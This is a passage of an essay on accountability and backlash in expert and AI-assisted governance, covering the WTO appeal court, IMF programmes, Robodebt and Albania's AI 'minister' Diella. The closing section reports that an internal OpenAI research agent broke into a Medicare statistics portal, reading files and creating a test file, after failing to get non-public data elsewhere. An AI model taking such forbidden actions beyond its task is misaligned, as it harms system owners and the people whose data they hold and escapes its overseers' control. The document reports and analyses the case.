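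Rerunning a forecast under different assumptions is least useful for judging the largest decisions. Economists can rerun the Greek forecast with a fiscal multiplier of 1. The IMF evaluators did something similar when they put later growth and inflation figures into the original debt projections, and found that without the eventual restructuring, Greek debt would have been heading for about 180% of GDP in 2020. But these exercises show only what the forecaster would have predicted under other assumptions, not what would have happened in Greece if the cuts had been slower.

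For routine decisions, the remedy could be as quick as the test. A tribunal that found that birthplace had affected decisions could order the ministry to run every past refusal again under a corrected system, which human caseworkers could not do in a week. But someone must have the power to order this. Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated fortnightly earnings by averaging annual income. Anyone with a payslip and a calculator could find this flaw, but finding it did not stop the debt notices.

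## Backlash and its human targets

People who cannot get an institution's mistake corrected may stop arguing about the mistake and turn against the institution or the people who run it. For example, flat owners who think their surveyor's slates cost too much oppose a policy, and cheaper tiles would satisfy them. Owners who want a different surveyor oppose an official, and those who want to abolish the post and vote on every repair themselves oppose an institution. A change of materials would not satisfy either of these groups, and their opposition becomes backlash once they organise.

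These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because people use whatever power they have. If the owners cannot reverse the decision about the slates but can refuse to renew the surveyor's contract, even those who object only to the slates have a reason to vote against her. Something similar happened at the WTO.

### Zürn on how expert authority becomes controversial

The political scientist Michael Zürn (2020), in *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority*, traces the backlash against international institutions to the way they justify their power. He argues that these institutions became much more intrusive after the Cold War, when they enforced peace, strengthened the protection of human rights and pressed governments to open their borders to trade. But their main claim to authority was technical competence, which he calls "a most bloodless legitimation narrative".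 They have little else to appeal to when their decisions hurt people, whereas a national government that raises taxes can also appeal to loyalty and a shared history.

Zürn's other explanation is partiality. Powerful states have more influence over international institutions. People can tolerate rules that favour some interests over others, but an institution that enforces its rules unevenly looks hypocritical. In domestic politics, he argues, central banks, constitutional courts and international organisations have locked in certain policies, and people with little education in particular feel that politics no longer includes them. Populists can then set the will of the people against the experts.

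The resulting challenges may be reformist, questioning how an institution uses its authority, or revisionist, questioning whether it should have that authority at all. Zürn lists five groups of dissenters: some rising powers, elected authoritarian populists, populist parties in established democracies, religious fundamentalists, and left-wing movements that operate across borders. They want very different things, but all think international institutions are too powerful.

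This account would explain why the postal union, which also rests on technical expertise but has never told a government to cut pensions, has provoked so little anger. It is less certain whether justifications cause the conflict. When Robert Keohane, another scholar of international institutions, put this question to Zürn, he replied that legitimacy is unlikely to be irrelevant because all five groups complain about it. Those complaints are weak evidence, since a government that only wanted to protect its steel industry would probably make them too, and Zürn accepts that some of them may be tactical.

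He is more convincing about which grievances have an effect. Dissenters need resources to mobilise, and their importance depends on those resources, not on how good their reasons are. The dissenter with the greatest effect on the WTO was its most powerful member.

### How the WTO lost its appeal court

Governments nominated candidates for the Appellate Body. A committee of the WTO's Director-General and the chairs of its main councils interviewed them, and the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member sits, made the appointments by consensus. Reappointment to a second term also required consensus (Choi, 2016, *US set to oust Korean judge from WTO appellate body*).

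Rulings, by contrast, took effect almost automatically, so a government that disliked them had no practical way to overturn them but could veto the people who wrote them.

The United States had used this power once before, when it declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American. Kanth (2016) recalls this precedent in *US body blow to DSU, creating systemic crisis*. On 12 May 2016, the Obama administration announced that it would block the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean trade law expert whose first term was about to end. It objected to his part in a series of decisions, according to Good Authority's *The U.S. is causing a major controversy in the World Trade Organization*.

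The United States named the Appellate Body decisions it objected to. Its clearest example was a dispute between Panama and Argentina over financial services. The Appellate Body had reversed the finding on which the rest of the case depended. By the American count, it then spent 46 pages, over two-thirds of its analysis, on questions that could no longer affect the outcome. The other decisions concerned Indian restrictions on farm imports and American duties on Chinese goods.

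*US stands alone in vetoing reappointment of Chang to AB* (Raja, 2016) reports that no government openly sided with the United States when WTO members met on 23 May, although Colombia's statement was ambiguous. The other Appellate Body members pointed out that no ruling was the work of one person. Three members heard each appeal and discussed it with the other four before deciding. In June, 15 WTO members accused the United States of undermining the trust on which the system rested, as Raja reports in *WTO members scold an isolated US over AB veto*.

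The trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz (2016), in *The Obama Administration's Attack on Appellate Body Independence*, described the veto as a threat to refuse reappointment to judges whose opinions annoyed American trade officials. He found it ironic that President Obama was then criticising the US Senate for refusing, for political reasons, to consider his Supreme Court nominee.

WTO members filled Chang's seat later in 2016, but from 2017, under President Trump, the United States blocked all new appointments. USTR's *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute Settlement Body* (2018) records one of many refusals, when the United States rejected a proposal from 36 WTO members (counting the EU as one) to start filling the vacancies. As terms expired and one member resigned to become South Korea's trade minister, the Appellate Body shrank to four members by the end of 2017 and three by October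 2018. Two more terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving one member when each appeal required three.

The Obama administration began the attack on individual judges. It was a mainstream government with strong legal views and an interest in protecting American industries, and it does not fit any of Zürn's five groups. A populist administration then extended the attack to the whole court. Zürn's theory may explain why so few American voters minded, but it does not explain how the dispute began.

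### The American complaints and the replies

The oldest complaint was that the Appellate Body had invented obligations. A country may charge an extra duty on goods that a foreign firm "dumps", meaning exports for less than it charges at home. Suppose a firm sells a machine for $100 at home and exports two, one for $90 and one for $110. On average it is not dumping. The United States counted the $90 sale as $10 of dumping and the $110 sale as zero, instead of minus $10, which gave $10 of dumping on $200 of exports, or 5%.

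The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this practice, known as zeroing. American officials said they had never agreed to give it up, and that the anti-dumping agreement required WTO judges to accept any permissible reading of its text. Defenders of the rulings replied that it also required a "fair comparison" between prices, and that a method is unfair if it finds dumping where the average shows none. Both arguments have some basis in the text, which negotiators had left vague because they disagreed.

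The Appellate Body also expected the panels that first heard each dispute to follow its earlier rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. The United States objected that only the member governments could interpret the treaties authoritatively. Defenders replied that traders need predictable law, which the WTO's rules list as a purpose of the system. To justify unnecessary findings, such as the 46 pages on financial services, they cited a rule requiring the body to address every issue raised in an appeal.

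The American case was stronger on deadlines. The rules limit every appeal to 90 days, but the Appellate Body often took longer, and in later years it did so without asking the parties. Its defenders blamed longer and more complicated appeals. That is a reason to change the deadline, but it does not entitle a court to ignore it. The United States also objected when members finished appeals after their terms expired. The body's own procedures had allowed this for two decades with little protest, and the American block on appointments made it more necessary.

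Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. Slammed At DSB For Blocking Korean Appellate Body Reappointment* reports that in May 2016 other governments generally agreed that the scope of the Appellate Body's authority was worth discussing. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador to the WTO, drafted a decision that would have reaffirmed the 90-day limit and stated that rulings did not create binding precedent. The United States rejected it, saying that members first had to understand why the Appellate Body had felt free to ignore the existing rules. There was some logic in this, since a court that has ignored existing rules may also ignore new ones. But no draft could meet that objection, so it became hard to tell whether the United States wanted to reform the Appellate Body or eliminate it.

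Zürn's distinction between reformist and revisionist challenges is difficult to apply here because many of the American complaints were reformist, but the method used to press them destroyed the institution they were meant to reform.

### What the collapse destroyed and what it corrected

The Appellate Body's last member left in November 2020, and all seven seats remain empty in 2026. Panels still hear disputes, but a government that loses can appeal to the vacant Appellate Body, which stops the ruling from becoming binding. In 2022, for example, the EU won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore, and Indonesia appealed. The United States did the same after losing cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs.

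In 2020 the EU, China and other members agreed to take appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead, and more have joined since. The agreement's rules address some of the United States' complaints. Arbitrators must decide only the issues needed to resolve the dispute, and they can set page limits to finish within 90 days. They issued the first award on time in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen chips. In 2025 arbitrators ruled for the EU against China in a patent dispute. Zürn cites research by Julia Morse and Keohane which found that dissatisfied governments seldom leave an institution and more often build a rival one. In this case the governments that wanted to keep the old court built the substitute, while the dissatisfied government, the United States, stayed in the WTO and did not join the new agreement.

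The criticisms could have led to these corrections without the Appellate Body's collapse. But its defenders had shown little urgency about its deadlines before 2016, when the United States began to threaten its existence. When opponents have no moderate way to change an institution, they may go from routine complaints to a veto without warning.

### Camdessus in Jakarta and Powell in Washington

On 15 January 1998, President Suharto was photographed in Jakarta bending over a table to sign Indonesia's agreement with the IMF while Michel Camdessus, the Fund's Managing Director, stood over him with his arms folded. The picture became a lasting symbol of the Asian financial crisis because it seemed to show a Western official forcing a sovereign country to surrender. Camdessus needed the approval of the IMF's 24-member Executive Board to grant the loan, but a photograph of the board at work would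 not have caused the same anger.

Indonesians could not remove Michel Camdessus, the IMF's managing director, but they could put pressure on their own president, Suharto. In May 1998 his government raised fuel prices as part of the IMF programme. Riots and mass protests followed, and he resigned after 32 years in power. More than a thousand people died in the riots. Many rioters attacked the shops and homes of ethnic Chinese Indonesians, who had set neither the fuel price nor the terms of the loan. Anger about an expert body's policy can therefore fall on people who had no part in the decision but are nearby and vulnerable.

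Criticism of the IMF's conduct in Asia led to some corrections. The IMF created its Independent Evaluation Office in 2001 and in 2002 told staff to limit loan conditions to those critical to a programme's success.

The recent pressure on the US Federal Reserve came from President Trump, who wanted lower interest rates. In 2025 he repeatedly insulted the chair, Jerome Powell, whom he had originally appointed, and threatened to dismiss him. In August he also tried to remove another governor, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. In January 2026 Powell disclosed that the Justice Department was threatening him with criminal charges over his testimony to Congress about building renovations. He called this a pretext for pressuring the Fed over interest rates.

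A committee of 12 sets interest rates, and the Fed chair has one vote on it but a good deal of influence. The president has no vote, but he can nominate the chair, and Powell's term as chair was due to end in May. At the end of April, the Senate Banking Committee approved Kevin Warsh as his successor by 13 votes to 11, the first vote on a Fed chair to split entirely along party lines, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Former Fed economist raises alarm on Warsh after historically partisan vote*. Warsh then took over.

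Presidents may influence the Federal Reserve more by meeting its chair than by abusing the chair in public. Cain (2026), in *By Loyalty and Leverage*, finds that presidents have influenced the Fed through direct meetings, and gives tentative evidence that they have not done so through Congress.

Americans' views of the Fed also divide along party lines. Binder, Couture and Smit (2025), in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*, found that from 2001 to 2023 the president's own party always trusted it most. But in 2025, even after Trump returned to office, Republicans still trusted it less than Democrats did, possibly because he had often attacked it. In *Perceived Political Bias of the Federal Reserve*, a survey experiment with 5,205 Americans, majorities of both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning respondents thought that the Fed favoured the other party.

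### An experiment on replacing the Fed chair with AI

If people distrust the Fed because they think the other party runs it, they might prefer an AI system that belongs to no party. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) tested this in *Ad Machina* with a summer 2024 survey of about 2,500 Americans, which asked whether they would support letting AI set the Fed's base interest rate. Trump had appointed Fed chair Jerome Powell and Biden had reappointed him, so the survey could truthfully describe him as the choice of a Republican or a Democratic president.

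Support for AI was higher among respondents who learned that the other party's president had appointed Powell than among those who learned that their own party's president had. The size of the difference varies across the three published abstracts. The current version reports an increase of "over 45%", presumably of a standard deviation, the unit in the other two. An earlier conference abstract by DiGiuseppe, Rommel and Kern reports 35%, and another by DiGiuseppe reports as much as 60%, with a confidence interval from 27% to 94%. The direction is the same in all three, but the wide interval is a good reason not to rely on any exact figure.

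The estimated 45% effect also applies only to respondents whose view of Powell's party changed because of what they read. Suppose the information changed that view for one person in three, had no effect on the others, and raised average support across the whole group by 15% of a standard deviation. The effect on those whose view changed would then be 45% of a standard deviation. A real announcement would probably move average opinion by much less than that.

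The experiment compares two levels of support and does not show that most Americans want AI to set interest rates. Its respondents were judging a system that had never raised anyone's mortgage payments. They may have thought it neutral because nobody had told them which president would choose its supplier or approve its instructions. AI systems soon get drawn into party politics. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that required federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality, which his own officials would define. A Democrat who preferred AI to a Republican Fed chair might change her mind if she learned that a Republican White House had certified the AI.

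### Whether delegating a decision shifts the blame

Politicians may also delegate hoping that someone else will take the blame. Scholars of the IMF have long suspected borrowing governments of this but have rarely tested whether it works. In *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?*, Abouharb, Brown and colleagues (2024) showed invented newspaper articles to 1,946 Kenyans around the start of 2024, when Kenya was raising taxes under an IMF programme. The first version said that the country needed new economic reforms. The second said that the IMF had left the government little choice, and the third added the opposition's reply that the government was responsible.

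Blaming the IMF led respondents to hold it more responsible, by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. But they held President William Ruto just as responsible as before when they rated him on a separate scale, and picked him less often only when they had to choose a single culprit. Support for Ruto rose by only 0.07 standard deviations, and this gain almost halved and lost statistical significance when the article included the opposition's reply.

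Events in Kenya were consistent with this. In June 2024, protesters against a new tax bill stormed parliament in Nairobi. Some carried placards attacking the IMF, but the protesters also demanded that President William Ruto resign. He withdrew the bill the next day.

*The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited* (Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2026) describes a similar experiment in Pakistan. It compared two strategies for a government, blaming the Fund openly or keeping quiet and hoping that others would blame it. Neither strategy shifted responsibility to the Fund.

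Delegation can still help a government in other ways. *Voters and the IMF* reports experiments in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, where the IMF's involvement raised support for unpopular policies. Voters resented the loss of sovereignty, but on average they cared more that the IMF's involvement made the crisis seem more likely to end. That advantage depends on results, so a government could hardly count on it for long in Greece, where the programme missed its forecasts badly. Poullikka's *The 2013 Cypriot Banking Crisis and Blame Attribution* found that survey respondents mainly blamed the central bank and the commercial banks, not either of the governments involved. But the survey was about a real crisis, so respondents may have blamed the banks because they thought the banks had caused it.

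Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran similar tests with algorithms. They gave Americans a story about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions an algorithm had advised the judge. In the first study, respondents blamed a judge who had followed the algorithm's advice 9% more than one who had decided alone. The difference was small and did not recur in a second study, but neither study found that following the advice reduced blame. Some respondents seem to have thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had neglected his duty to use his own judgement.

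Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*. The 2,483 people they studied in the Netherlands held a public body just as responsible when an algorithm discriminated as when its staff did, but less responsible if an outside company had developed the algorithm. This exception may matter more than the main finding, because most governments buy their AI systems from outside companies.

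By contrast, *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) found that 1,098 Chinese respondents blamed the authorities less for errors when AI had made or assisted with the decision. Chinese respondents may trust the technology more, or be less willing to blame officials in a survey. China's lack of an opposition party to challenge the government's excuses may also matter, but this is a guess based on the Kenyan result, and nobody has tested it directly. All these experiments measure reactions to one short text, which is very different from months of news coverage in which others reject a minister's attempt to blame the software.

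### Where opposition to AI-run governance might go

One prediction is that AI-run governance will cause less backlash because it gives the public no visible person to blame. The *Ad Machina* experiment and the Chinese study offer some support, but the American and Dutch studies suggest that people still blame the officials in charge. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plans for AI in government and no visible protest movement against them, but it bans political parties, so the absence of protest is poor evidence of consent.

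Delegating decisions to an AI system also does not easily remove the people whom the public can blame. When Albania presented its AI minister, Diella, in 2025, the opposition directed its protests at the prime minister who had appointed her. A more serious case arose in England in August 2020, after the government had cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic. An algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Students outside the education ministry chanted obscenities about the algorithm, but they also called for the education secretary to be sacked. The government abandoned the algorithm's grades within four days. The head of the exam regulator resigned, and the prime minister replaced the ministry's most senior civil servant.

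Much of the evidence from 2025 also fits a second prediction, that backlash will move to ministers, developers and data centres. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency used AI tools to help choose which US government contracts to cancel. Protesters gathered outside the showrooms of Tesla, his car company, and vandals damaged some of its cars. Most protesters were angry about job cuts and the power of an unelected billionaire, and the software was a minor issue. If a government used AI more heavily, opponents might still target the most prominent person connected with it, and developers of AI systems are already famous.

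Data centres have attracted more sustained opposition. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a large one after residents protested about the water and electricity it would use. In November voters in Georgia replaced two members of the commission that regulates the state's electricity company, after a campaign about rising bills that focused heavily on data centres. These disputes were about water and bills, not AI-run governance, but they show where opponents have power. Residents who dislike AI cannot vote on how a company trains its models, but they can object to a building. Similarly, the United States could veto the WTO's judges even though it could not overturn the WTO's rulings. If governments begin to make important decisions with AI systems housed in data centres, people who object to those decisions may join the people who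 object to the centres' water use.

The remaining prediction is that people will resent an AI system's decisions but have no outlet for their resentment. Andrew Sorota, who works on AI and democracy, begins *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* with an Isaac Asimov story in which machines run the world economy and quietly sideline the conspirators who try to undermine them. Sorota thinks that citizens are already used to a "paradigm of deference", in which they vote every few years and leave daily decisions to others. On this view, people might do nothing about decisions they resent, because they have had little practice at objecting and cannot see whom to object to.

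Resentment of this kind is hard to detect because it produces no protests to count, but there are reasons to expect it in some parts of government. England's students received their grades on the same morning, compared them at once, and had the support of parents, teachers and journalists. A benefit claimant receives a refusal alone and may not know that the system has refused thousands of others. She is also likely to have little money or time to organise, and on Zürn's account these resources matter more than the strength of her case. Australia's Robodebt notices went to households separately, and the scheme lasted for years. If the ministry bought its system from an outside company, the Dutch experiment suggests that people will also blame the ministry less, though they may have no way to reach the company.

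Sudden losses that many people suffer together will probably bring protests against a minister, even if an AI system made the decision, while small losses that people suffer separately may bring no protest at all. AI-run governance would then face more pressure to correct mistakes that harm organised groups than mistakes that harm poor and isolated people. Officials could count appeals and complaints to detect hidden resentment, but claimants will complain about an AI system only if someone has told them that it decided their case.

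## Responsibility when no official made the decision

A claimant who finds out that an AI system refused her benefit will probably want to know whose fault it was. Accountability does not settle that, because a minister can explain a mistake to parliament, and even resign over it, when she had no part in it and nobody blames her. Philosophers since Aristotle have mostly agreed that a person is to blame only if she could have acted differently and made a difference, and knew, or should have known, what her action might do. A surgeon who never opened the patient's notes, for example, is not excused by being unaware of the allergy.

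### Many hands, two gaps and a crumple zone

Suppose a benefits office wrongly stops a disabled man's payments, and he loses his flat. The search for someone to blame can go wrong in several ways, depending on how the office reached its decision.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). For example, a tenant might be evicted after one official drafts a rule that is slightly too strict, another removes a question from the form, a third cuts the appeals team, and a clerk applies the rule. Each of them had some control over the outcome and knew part of what was happening, but none controlled it alone or knew what all the others were doing.

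Thompson preferred to judge each official on what she did and what she knew at the time. He rejected both the custom of blaming whoever is at the top and the idea of blaming the whole organisation equally. Other people's contributions do not reduce an official's blame, so the one who cut the appeals team may bear considerable blame even if she never saw the form.

International bodies have long had trouble assigning responsibility for shared decisions. The IMF's staff and Executive Board, the European Commission, the ECB and the euro area governments all shaped the Greek loan programme. It is hard to say how much of the damage each is responsible for, but at every stage a person could have asked further questions.

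*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, argues that neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns can predict what it will do, so neither can fairly be blamed. Suppose the benefits office uses a system that has learned from old files to treat a long break in someone's medical records as a sign of fraud. The disabled man has such a break because he was too ill to travel to his appointments. Nobody wrote this rule or knew it existed. The knowledge condition fails, and so does control, because people cannot steer behaviour they cannot foresee.

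John Danaher, who wrote about algocracy, described a further gap in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). A law could require the office to restore the man's payments and compensate him for the flat even if nobody proved fault, but he might still want somebody punished. The system caused the harm but cannot deserve punishment, and the people around it lack the knowledge or control that would make them deserve it. Danaher worried that the public would find a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law, though he noted that opponents of retribution might see a chance to move away from it.

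The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied cases in which the wrong person is blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operators absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the machine. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control within minutes. Much of the public discussion was about pilot error, although years of automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

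In the benefits office, the operator would be a clerk who has thirty seconds for each file and cannot see the system's reasons. She lacks control and probably knowledge, but her name is on the refusal. The United States did something slightly similar when it vetoed one WTO judge over rulings that three judges had made, although he, unlike the clerk, had a vote on them.

### Ethics sinks

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, write that treating the machine itself as the responsible party creates an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that goes unnoticed because everyone thinks blame has already been assigned. An official who tells the disabled man that "the system decided" helps to create one.

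Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI makes ethics sinks inevitable. Their argument starts from the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which a civil servant gives up much of her freedom to act on her own opinions. In return, she carries little personal blame, provided that she follows the rules and someone above her answers to elected politicians. This bargain depends on penalties that people mind, such as losing rank, income or liberty. Developers can make an AI system respond to incentives, but an operator can just as easily remove that response or delete the memory it depends on. Schmitz and Bryson argue that switching off a faulty system no more holds it responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

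All responsibility therefore has to stay with people, and Schmitz and Bryson propose a framework with three requirements. An office should keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. People who work with a system should be able to verify that it functions correctly. And an office should introduce AI only where it does not damage the faithful execution of the law or stewardship, their term for the civil service's capacity to keep government stable over the long term. Stewardship depends partly on officials having different moral outlooks, because some of them will question a bad instruction or report it. An office that replaced many of them with one system would lose that variety.

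The framework also explains what is wrong with a moral crumple zone. A person can fairly take responsibility only if she has room to use her own judgement and something to lose. The clerk with thirty seconds for each file has plenty to lose, but she cannot fairly take responsibility because she has no room to use her judgement.

Responsibility depends mainly on the requirement that people can verify the system, and Schmitz and Bryson seem too optimistic about meeting it. They argue that officials need not understand how a system works so long as they can check what it produces, and that this will stay feasible while laws and policy outcomes remain readable to humans. Their example is a system that marks the points on which two documents disagree. An official can check that in minutes, but to check whether a system was right to refuse a disability claim, she may have to redo the whole assessment,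 and a ten-year forecast takes ten years to check. Verification also requires someone who wants to know the answer, even when checking is easy.

### How Robodebt invented income

The debts that Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated were very easy to check. Entitlement to benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures typically covered a whole year. When the two sets of records did not match, staff had previously tended to ask employers for details. Robodebt left that work to claimants, and if they did not reply or could not supply old payslips, it generally divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights.

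Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year. She then loses her job and spends the second half on benefits, correctly reporting that she earns nothing.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 in total |
| Income per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 in total |
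| Apparent undeclared income per fortnight | none | A$1,000 | A$13,000 in total |

The yearly total is right, but the system assigns A$1,000 of undeclared income to every fortnight she was on benefits. Under a simplified test that withdraws 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$100, the woman would appear to have been overpaid A$450 each fortnight and would get a bill for A$5,850. The average would have been accurate if she had earned a steady A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so the method failed mainly for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of a year.

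Jones's *Fearful and forceless* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against 433,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The settlement that followed was mostly money the government returned or stopped demanding, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The A$112 million and A$475 million together come to roughly A$1,350 per person, before legal costs. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

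### The decision-makers behind the scheme

The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, delivered her 990-page report in July 2023. She called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (The Canberra Times, *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*) and established who had done what.

In late 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging of this kind was inconsistent with social security law. Early in 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, that the scheme would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to cabinet said no new legislation was needed. Holmes found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask the obvious question of why the advice had changed. He rejected her findings. She also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading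 and stayed silent.

Holmes also criticised two other ministers for what they did once the scheme was running. She found that Alan Tudge had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage complaints. She concluded that Christian Porter could not rationally have been satisfied that the scheme was lawful, because he did not know what the cabinet proposal had contained about averaging.

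According to Holmes, these people had enough control to ask questions or stop the scheme, and they either knew about its problems or should have found out. Robodebt was therefore a problem of many hands, and Holmes dealt with it much as Thompson recommended, by judging each person's responsibility separately. She could do this because the technology was simple. The system divided by 26 because people had chosen that method, and they had argued about it in documents that she could compel departments to produce.

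The scheme also shows both the value and the limits of the stewardship that Schmitz and Bryson describe. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts, but they did not stop it. Her verification had worked, but she had no authority to act on what she found.

### What happened to them

Holmes referred six public officials to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate them. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reproduces a statement in which the commission argued that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, that repeated investigations would be oppressive, and that it could not impose a sanction. The commission's head had left the decision to a deputy to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest, but an inspector later found that he had remained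 too involved. After an independent review, the commission did investigate the officials.

Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour heard 39 witnesses in private and published a 445-page report in 2026. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an Independent Australia opinion piece that strongly criticises her methods, concedes that press accounts of the report "all but exonerated" Morrison and Campbell. This need not contradict Holmes, because corruption is a narrower charge than failing in one's duty, and a minister can neglect an obvious question without being corrupt.

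The Public Service Commission, which polices officials' conduct, went further. By its final count in September 2024, it had found that 12 current or former public servants had breached their obligations. Their agencies could reprimand, fine or demote those who still worked for the government, but not those who had left.

Nearly half a million people thus have an official account of who was responsible but have seen little punishment, because the available penalties were weak or came too late. An inquiry found people at fault, so this differs from Danaher's retribution gap, in which nobody deserves to be punished. A government could make its automated systems perfectly traceable and still punish the people at fault too lightly or too late.

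### Diella and the tenders it has not decided

Holding anyone responsible sounded much harder with Diella, Albania's AI minister. Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people obtain official documents online. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama declared that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and that they would become completely free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. His government gave no details of human oversight.

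Diella's title of minister has little legal substance. Albania's constitution reserves the post for people eligible to sit in parliament, and the president's decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and operating the virtual minister, without appointing Diella to the post. The opposition nevertheless asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or facilitated a fraud, and suggested the programmer (Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*). In a speech that the government played in parliament, the avatar claimed to have no relatives to favour and no friends to reward with contracts, though the people who operate it presumably have both.

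The Tirana Times reported that on 16 December 2025 anti-corruption prosecutors announced an investigation into tenders at the National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella, and that two of the agency's senior officials were placed under house arrest. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises an account by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, prosecutors accuse the officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. Prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director, but had indicted nobody by August 2026. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

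The allegations remain unproven, but they show how part of the opposition's question can be answered. If somebody rigged Diella's instructions to favour a supplier, the police would arrest that person and trace the money, as in other corruption cases. The question is hard only when the system makes a mistake without anyone having tampered with it.

Diella does not appear to have decided any tenders. There is no public record of a contract that it awarded, and the government's timetable implies that it could not have awarded one yet. In an undated statement, apparently from September 2026, the economy minister hoped to bring AI into public procurement by the following autumn (Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*). In a later speech, Rama announced that the government was ready to start building the new electronic procurement system.

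The government has also changed what it promises. Rama has denied that he is delegating final decisions to Diella. In the government's summary of his speech, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology supports every step while humans still make the decisions. He has announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. According to Albeu, he acknowledged that this was "contrary to what was said at the beginning" and promised that losing bidders could inspect every page of the process, which would be "manually auditable".

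Manual audits would help if bidders could see the criteria and the scores as well as the paperwork. But Rama also wants Diella to oversee the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, which often determine who wins. Suppose twelve firms bid for a road, the system ranks them, and a procurement officer signs the award. If she has no time to examine the other eleven bids, keeping the decision formally human, as promised, mainly means that she takes the blame for the system's choice.

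### A company before a parliamentary committee

Australia has also had to deal with an AI system that took actions nobody had instructed it to take. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

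The case is useful here because nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agent to break in, and a public forum then tried to find out who was responsible. It was not an example of governance by AI, since the agent made no public decisions.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it a week later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why OpenAI had taken so long and why government systems had not detected the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

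An Australian parliamentary committee on AI called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI declined, and the committee has little practical power over someone in California. He sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who opened the hearing in Sydney on 6 October with an apology (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

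The hearing produced some real answers. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, and accepted that it should have told the government sooner. When asked why it had not contacted ministers directly, he said "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*), but his answer did not identify those people. He also promised real-time monitoring of models in training and immediate notification, and the committee can later ask whether OpenAI kept these promises.

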